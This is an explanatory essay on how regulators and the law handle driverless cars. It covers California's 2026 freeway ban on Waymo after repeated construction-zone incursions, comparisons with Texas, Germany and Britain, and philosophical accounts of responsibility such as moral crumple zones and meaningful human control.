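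To act so quickly, the DMV had to find an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could be completed. It must normally give 30 days' notice before restricting a commercial permit. A company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), but the finding concerned the likelihood of an injury. Workers on foot behind a row of cones depend on traffic staying out, and the cars had repeatedly driven in. The DMV said the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

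Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips elsewhere, although the DMV has no authority outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company kept operating on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The order was still in force on 18 November, and Potter reported that the DMV had set no timetable for lifting it. Waymo must first show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

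### Acting after thirteen incidents

Waymo needs only minutes to change where its cars drive, but more than five weeks passed between the incident of 11 April and those of 18 May that led to the restrictions. The slow step was deciding that separate incidents had a common cause, since a single incursion might have come from a badly placed sign. Thirteen incursions, any of which could have killed a worker, had occurred by the time the pattern was clear enough to act on.

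California's order came much sooner, six days after the first November incursion. The DMV already knew about the earlier failures, and its rules allowed it to restrict the service narrowly without closing it. This is a good argument for graduated powers, because a regulator that can only suspend a permit entirely may wait longer to act. A freeway ban also has drawbacks, since trips move to streets with more junctions and pedestrians, but ending the service would have larger ones.

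The weaker part of the oversight was the judgement that the June correction had worked. Waymo's cars had been back on freeways for 14 weeks before the Burlingame incident. If there were no incursions in that time, the correction would have seemed to work, but a rare fault can go 14 weeks without appearing.

Road testing alone would probably miss such a fault, as a rough calculation shows. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 35 million miles in April and May. If a tenth of those miles were on freeways, there was one incursion per 270,000 freeway miles. A company driving the 25,000 test miles that California requires for a new type of road would then have had less than a one-in-ten chance of finding the problem.

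The DMV must now judge whether Waymo's next correction works, and a few months without an incursion would again be poor evidence. Waymo could test the correction by replaying every recorded incursion in simulation, building closures with different signs and cone patterns on a test track, and sending cars past real roadworks with a specialist at the wheel. If the cars still entered a closure in any of these tests, the DMV would have good reason to keep the ban.

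Planned closures also allow a simpler control. The road authority knows about them in advance, so a fleet manager can block the affected stretches of road on the cars' map before the crew arrives. This would work even if the software missed every sign. It would not help with an emergency closure or a crew that starts early, and it depends on somebody keeping the list of closures accurate.

Oversight after the event works reasonably well when a fault causes near misses first and somebody reports them. It does not protect the first victim of a fault that gives no warning. To catch such faults, the public depends on tests before release, which the company largely designs and judges itself.

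### Texas and Germany

Texas long allowed driverless services with little state involvement. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, after robotaxis blocked first responders. The regulations are based on a 2025 state law that requires a company to get authorisation before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a driver. The company certifies that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails.

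Texas differs from California mainly in requiring less proof from a company before it starts. Texas relies mostly on the company's own statement and does not set a fixed testing mileage, as California does, so a service can open sooner and the state depends more on its power to intervene later. California's 50,000 miles of testing prove fairly little, so the missing mileage requirement matters less than the lack of a requirement for a safety case as detailed as California's.

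Under a law Germany passed in 2021, the federal motor transport authority approves the Level 4 vehicle, and an authority in the relevant state approves the area where it will operate. Each vehicle must also have a technical supervisor who can switch it off remotely and approve a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule. Germany makes the power to approve such manoeuvres part of its permit system, whereas California leaves the details of these decisions largely to companies.

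In the EU, UN Regulation No. 156 also requires a carmaker to check whether a software update affects an approved system and, if it does, to seek a new or extended approval. This closes the gap in California's list but slows releases. The rule might not have prevented the freeway incursions, because an examiner would have had to think of testing the kinds of closure that the software misread. Germany also has far fewer driverless cars in service, so its record cannot yet show whether advance approval reveals more faults than Californian companies find themselves.

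### The companies' case for national rules

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo and Tesla asked Congress for a national framework. They argue that the same car running the same software should not need a different set of evidence in every state. Without a national framework, a driverless lorry travelling from Texas to California would have to satisfy two regulators on one trip. They also argue that a confusing mixture of state laws slows American firms in competition with Chinese ones.

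The traditional division of powers partly supports the argument. In the United States, the federal government regulates how carmakers build vehicles, while the states license drivers and set traffic laws. When software is the driver, a state that examines the driver's competence is also examining the vehicle's design. Fifty separate reviews of one safety case would waste much expert time, and most states could not staff a review as thorough as California's.

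The freeway case can support either state or national control. California's order applied only in California, and cars with the same fault could legally have continued on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin if Waymo had not withdrawn them. A national regulator with the same power could have restricted all five areas at once. But NHTSA had already overseen a recall for this problem in June, and when the problem returned, a state agency took the cars off the road.

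Dividing authority as Germany does would address much of the companies' objection. A federal agency could review the software and safety case once, while states and cities kept the power to close roads, declare emergency zones and restrict a fleet that causes trouble locally. Rules would still vary somewhat between states, but mostly on where and when the cars may drive, which a fleet manager can change without rewriting the software. If a national law also removed those state and city powers, a state could not issue an order like California's in November, and only NHTSA or Waymo itself could keep the cars off the freeway.

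## Who is responsible when nobody in the car is driving

A regulator can bar a fleet from the freeway, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular mistake. Traffic law places most duties on the driver, who must obey signals, give way, stay sober and stop after a crash. When police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had no driver to ticket.

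Sending a traffic ticket to a company would be simple. Responsibility for serious offences is harder to assign, because blame normally requires both control and knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some civil liability needs only a fairly simple causal link between a person and the harm, while criminal liability usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

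The driver of an ordinary car can usually see the scene and knows enough about how the car behaves. In a driverless car, the engineers know how the software behaves but are not at the scene, a remote assistant can view the scene but may know little about the software, and the passenger has neither advantage. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The opposite danger is that people respond to the gap by blaming whoever was closest.

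### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system, by taking the blame when the system fails despite having had limited control.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. No instrument measured the level they needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

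Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. But under its certification terms, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

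Elish doesn't claim that these operators made no mistakes, or that every automated system produces a crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the blame went to its software. Its operators had no way to detect the fault, and investigators had worked for months before the public heard about it. A crumple zone is more likely when an accident becomes news immediately and someone was visibly at the controls. Elish writes more about public blame than legal liability, although she expects one to influence the other.

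### The prosecution after Tempe

The Uber crash in Tempe had both features. Within days, television channels were showing video of the test driver looking down. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Elish's paper came out before prosecutors had charged anyone.

In 2019 prosecutors said they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide the following year, according to Shepardson of Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, as Newsday reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison, while the endangerment conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving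 Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

Vasquez's case fits Elish's idea only in part, because she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments gave misleading readings. Her brakes and steering worked, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to use them. Endangerment seems a fair description of looking at a phone while supervising a test car.

The concept better explains who escaped blame. Uber's staff had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking and left one poorly supervised person to do monitoring that people do badly. Yet Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. Criminal law handles such a case badly because several people made those decisions over many months, and none led to the death by itself. In contrast, a camera had recorded Vasquez looking away. The reduced charge may reflect some recognition that others shared the fault,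 but plea bargains have many causes.

The philosophical work on meaningful human control supplies a better test, which also covers whether the company had given its driver a job that a person could do.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, proposed two necessary conditions for such control and applied them briefly to cars.

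Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help somebody doesn't meet the first requirement, because the phobia would keep him indoors however good his reasons for leaving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, so they apply the same requirements to people and machine together.

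The first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The test is what it would do if the facts were different, an idea they take from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. For a car facing a school bus, the condition has two halves:

- If children are getting on or off, the car waits.
- If the bus has finished loading and switched off its signals, the car goes.

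Both must hold across a wide range of circumstances, because a system can get the right result for the wrong reason. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car that stopped for school buses only when the traffic around it had stopped would seem to obey the law, but it would fail to stop if it reached the bus first.

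The reasons the system tracks do not have to be those of anyone in the car. For automated driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require the system to follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not one driver's private interpretation of them. Engineers can also improve tracking by changing the road. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still meet the tracking condition in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

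The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This responsibility can begin well before the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink.

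At least one person must both understand the system and feel responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave its use to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Uber's test programme looks similar. Its engineers knew that the software would not brake hard in an emergency and relied on the driver to intervene. The driver had that duty but apparently trusted the car enough to look away.

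Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. If a company deliberately programmed its cars to speed, the cars would be under meaningful human control, and the company would be to blame.

### A backup driver, a remote assistant and a fleet company

| Who | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Backup driver | The car responds to this person's reasons only if they are watching and have time to act | Doubtful if the driver has the duty but misjudges what the car can do |
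| Remote assistant | Can supply a meaning that the software missed, or replace a correct response with a wrong one | Doubtful, since the assistant may know little about how the software uses an answer |
| Fleet company | Depends on the software, its testing and the limits on where it drives | Possible if somebody knows the system's weaknesses, can withdraw the cars and accepts responsibility for them |

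Suppose a robotaxi brakes for a child who runs out from behind a van. Nobody takes part in that decision, but it can still satisfy both conditions. Engineers decided that protecting people on foot matters more than keeping to schedule, and they tested the car with children appearing at many distances and speeds. A safety director knows when detection becomes unreliable, can keep the cars off the road at those times, and accepts that she would have to answer for a death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a person can be in control without being nearby or being the immediate cause.

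Having a human in the loop guarantees little. Somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has almost no control over the result. The Austin school bus case is worse, because the Waymo had correctly stopped and then drove on after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. For that decision, human involvement seems to have broken the tracking that the car had achieved alone.

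Tracing is uncertain in Austin too. The agent may not have known how much weight the software would give to a "No", and whoever designed the question may have regarded the agent as the safeguard. If only the agent were blamed, Austin would be a clearer crumple zone than Tempe, because Vasquez could have looked up and braked, whereas the agent did not choose the question's wording and could not brake once the car had set off. That judgement could change when investigators establish what the agent could see.

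The freeway incursions show the opposite pattern. Tracking was poor because Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to respond to the reasons for closing a lane. But from April the company had people who knew about the problem and could withdraw the cars, which they did in May. That knowledge makes it easier to hold Waymo responsible for sending the cars back in July.

### Whether anyone can measure it

Neither condition has a scale for measuring how well it is met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require "sufficient" responsiveness and accept that somebody must set a threshold for each use. Veluwenkamp also finds an ambiguity in the existing account, which he thinks must be resolved before designers can apply the account.

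Heikoop and Hagenzieker tried to quantify human control by counting what a driver has to do. Besides driving skills, they listed 254 traffic rules and 64 kinds of behaviour for unfamiliar situations, then estimated how many of each remained with the person as automation increased. These counts are useful for measuring how much work is left for the human, but they are a poor measure of tracking because a Level 4 car might leave its occupant almost nothing to do and still respond to the right reasons.

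Traffic offers a more direct test than war, because much of what a car should respond to is written down. Engineers can take a recorded scene, change one fact, such as whether a bus has its signals on, and check whether the car changes its behaviour accordingly. The share of scenes in which it does is a rough measure of tracking. To test tracing, an investigator could ask the responsible manager which faults the fleet is known to have and what would lead the manager to withdraw it, and a manager who could not answer would fail the test.

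Choosing a pass mark and deciding which reasons are relevant would still be political. Parents outside the school in Santa Monica may have wanted every car to pass at walking pace, while passengers generally want to reach their destinations and the law allowed 25 mph, so a car could obey the law and still disappoint the parents. The theory leaves room for disagreement about which reasons are relevant but can't resolve it, so legislators have to.

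### Many hands

A second objection is that responsibility in a large company may fall on no one. A single wrong manoeuvre might involve the people who labelled the training images, a perception engineer, a test manager, a remote assistant and the executive who approved the release. Each has a small share of the control and part of the knowledge. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands and, as Elish notes, used the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine as an example. Blaming the machine's manufacturer spared the operators but did not identify which of the company's programmers and executives were at fault.

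Supporters of the tracing condition can reply that it is meant to detect exactly this. If nobody in a company both understands the fleet's limits and accepts responsibility for them, the fleet isn't under meaningful human control, and the company shouldn't run it until somebody does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is always able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to find a culprit afterwards.

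A company could nominally satisfy this condition by appointing a figurehead who takes the blame for failures but has no power to prevent them. To avoid that, the person needs accurate reports of failures and the authority to stop the cars. The person must also understand what the system can do and what may result, which is possible even if nobody can understand how software trained on driving data works. For example, a manager can know that the cars misread some closure signs without knowing why. Before the first such failure, though, the manager may not know even that, and can answer only for the decision to put the cars on the road after a given amount of testing.

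Another answer is to hold the company liable, whether or not any employee knew of the fault, instead of looking for a responsible individual. This is simpler and gives the company a reason to find faults early, but a rich company may treat fines as a running cost. British law tries to hold both companies and individuals liable.

### Britain's three roles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides a driver's responsibilities among three parties.

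The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't driving. This person isn't guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives itself, but still has a driver's other duties, such as being fit and qualified to drive. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the user-in-charge chooses not to move.

If the car issues a demand for the user-in-charge to take over, their immunity lasts until the period allowed for the handover ends. After that, they are legally responsible as a driver, even if they haven't touched the wheel. But the car must also respond safely if they don't take over, and if it fails to do so and an offence results, they keep the immunity. By requiring the car to handle a missed handover, the law partly solves the problem that Elish found in aircraft certification. A person who does take over is also protected from the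 consequences of what the car did earlier, unless their own driving then falls below a careful and competent standard and contributes to the offence.

The authorised self-driving entity is the company responsible for making sure the car continues to drive safely and legally. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can order the company to correct the problem, compensate people or pay a penalty. Officials ask whether the car's behaviour would have been an offence if a person had been in control, assuming nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind, so they don't have to attribute knowledge to the software.

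The third party is a licensed operator, which oversees journeys with no user-in-charge and has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them.

The Automated Vehicles Act also excludes the arrangement Uber used in Tempe. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone in the front seat or a control room monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot get authorisation for a car that depends on a human to catch its mistakes.

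To deal with the problem of many hands, the government may require a company to nominate someone, with their consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company gives false safety information or withholds what it must disclose, the nominated person also commits the offence, unless they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it is guilty too. Section 24 of the Act sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for the offence. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured somebody.

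These offences punish deception and withholding information, so an engineer who makes an honest mistake doesn't commit one. They would apply to a company that disabled emergency braking and hid it. They would do less about a company that openly reported a poor design. In that case, the government's remedy is to refuse or withdraw authorisation.

British officials could also question remote staff abroad more easily than American officials can. They may order a company to make a worker available for interview, by video if necessary, even if the worker has no other connection with the United Kingdom. The company must take all reasonable steps to comply.

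Much of the framework still depended on further regulations in late July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and consultation on the draft ran until 9 September. The protections for users-in-charge and the penalties for authorised entities cannot apply until a vehicle is authorised.

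Some other parts of the Act were in force by December 2026. A ban on tampering with a vehicle has covered its driving software since 1 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The permit scheme for automated passenger services began on 15 May. Restrictions on advertising a car as "self-driving" start on 7 January 2027. *Liability to Licensing* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) notes that a 2018 law is also in force. Under that law, the insurer of a vehicle on an official list pays people injured while the vehicle was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

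### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 vehicles since an amendment took effect in July 2021. The Act gives duties to the manufacturer, the technical supervisor and the keeper, which is usually the company running the vehicle.

The supervisor must be a human. Besides approving manoeuvres and switching the vehicle off, this person must assess the warnings the vehicle sends about its condition and contact the passengers when it has stopped itself. The law does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously and does not treat the supervisor as the driver.

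The keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks. Like the keeper of any car in Germany, it is also liable for injuries regardless of fault. The supervisor is liable only for harm caused by their own negligence, and the keeper's insurance must cover that liability. The manufacturer can be liable for a defect.

Naming a responsible human helps with tracing, because that person knows in advance that they will have to answer for certain decisions. But they could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over, particularly if they supervise many vehicles and have only seconds to judge a situation from video. Insurance protects the supervisor financially but not from prosecution, because Germany's general law on negligent killing and injury still applies. The requirement that the vehicle verify a manoeuvre offers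 some protection, but only if its sensors can measure the danger.

At Level 3, German law gives the person in the driving seat more responsibility than the British plan does. A driver in Germany may look away from the road, but must take over when the car requests it or when it should be obvious that the system is no longer operating as intended. The second duty requires some of the vigilance that people struggle to maintain. Under the British plan, a user-in-charge who receives no demand to take over would generally keep their immunity.

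### California's notices of noncompliance

California has taken a narrower approach. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car commit a moving violation has been able to send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" under rules the California DMV adopted in April. These rules define the manufacturer as the company that fitted the automated driving system and holds the permit, so a notice about a Waymo goes to Waymo, not to Jaguar, which built many of its cars.

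News reports described this as ticketing. Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, quotes an engineering professor as saying that "autonomy does not remove responsibility". But the DMV's announcement describes the notices as a way to improve visibility and accountability. The penalties it lists are limits on a company's permit, and it doesn't mention fines. An order like the freeway ban in November is the nearest equivalent to losing a driving licence.

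The number of notices a fleet receives will need to be judged against how far it drives. A fleet that drives a million miles in a week and receives ten notices has one for every 100,000 miles. A person who drives 12,500 miles a year takes eight years to cover that distance, and few people would worry about one ticket in eight years. However, police miss most violations by both people and machines. The new rules require companies to report their mileage, so a rate can be calculated, but a fair comparison would also require knowing how often officers stop human drivers for the same violations.

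A notice names the company but not the cause of the violation. If a car illegally passes a school bus, the notice is the same whether the software or a remote assistant misread the signals. This helps the police officer, who cannot determine the cause at the roadside. Someone at the DMV then has to ask what the cause was, or the company may correct the wrong thing.

### A wrong turn, an unanswered request and a wrong answer

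Three ordinary mistakes illustrate the differences. A driverless car may make an illegal turn on its own, request help and get no reply, or break a traffic rule because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

| Mistake | Britain, once the roles are in force | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal turn | The authorised self-driving entity | The keeper for any injury, and the manufacturer if a defect caused it | The manufacturer, through a notice |
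| Unanswered request | The licensed operator, if it broke a licensing requirement | The keeper, and the supervisor if negligent | The permit holder, though the rules set no maximum wait |
| Assistant's wrong answer | Usually the entity, sometimes the operator | The supervisor if negligent, and the keeper for any injury | The manufacturer, through a notice |

The table leaves out most private claims. In California, for example, an injured person can still sue the company for negligence or for a defective product, whether or not the police take action.

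The British entry for a wrong answer is the least obvious. The entity avoids a penalty for a traffic offence only if an operator's failure to meet a licensing requirement "wholly caused" the offence. That exception probably would not cover the events in Austin, because a trained agent who makes an honest mistake may not have breached any requirement, and the entity's own software accepted the answer. This seems right, because the entity designed the question and decided how far the car would rely on the reply.

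For a company like Waymo, which develops the software and runs the fleet, the distinction would mostly determine which of its two approvals was at risk. It would matter far more if one company supplied the driving system and another employed the assistants. Each would have reason to blame the other, and the outcome could depend on logs showing what the car sent, what the assistant saw and whether the software would have moved without the assistant's answer. In Germany, investigators of the same mistake would start with the supervisor who approved the manoeuvre.
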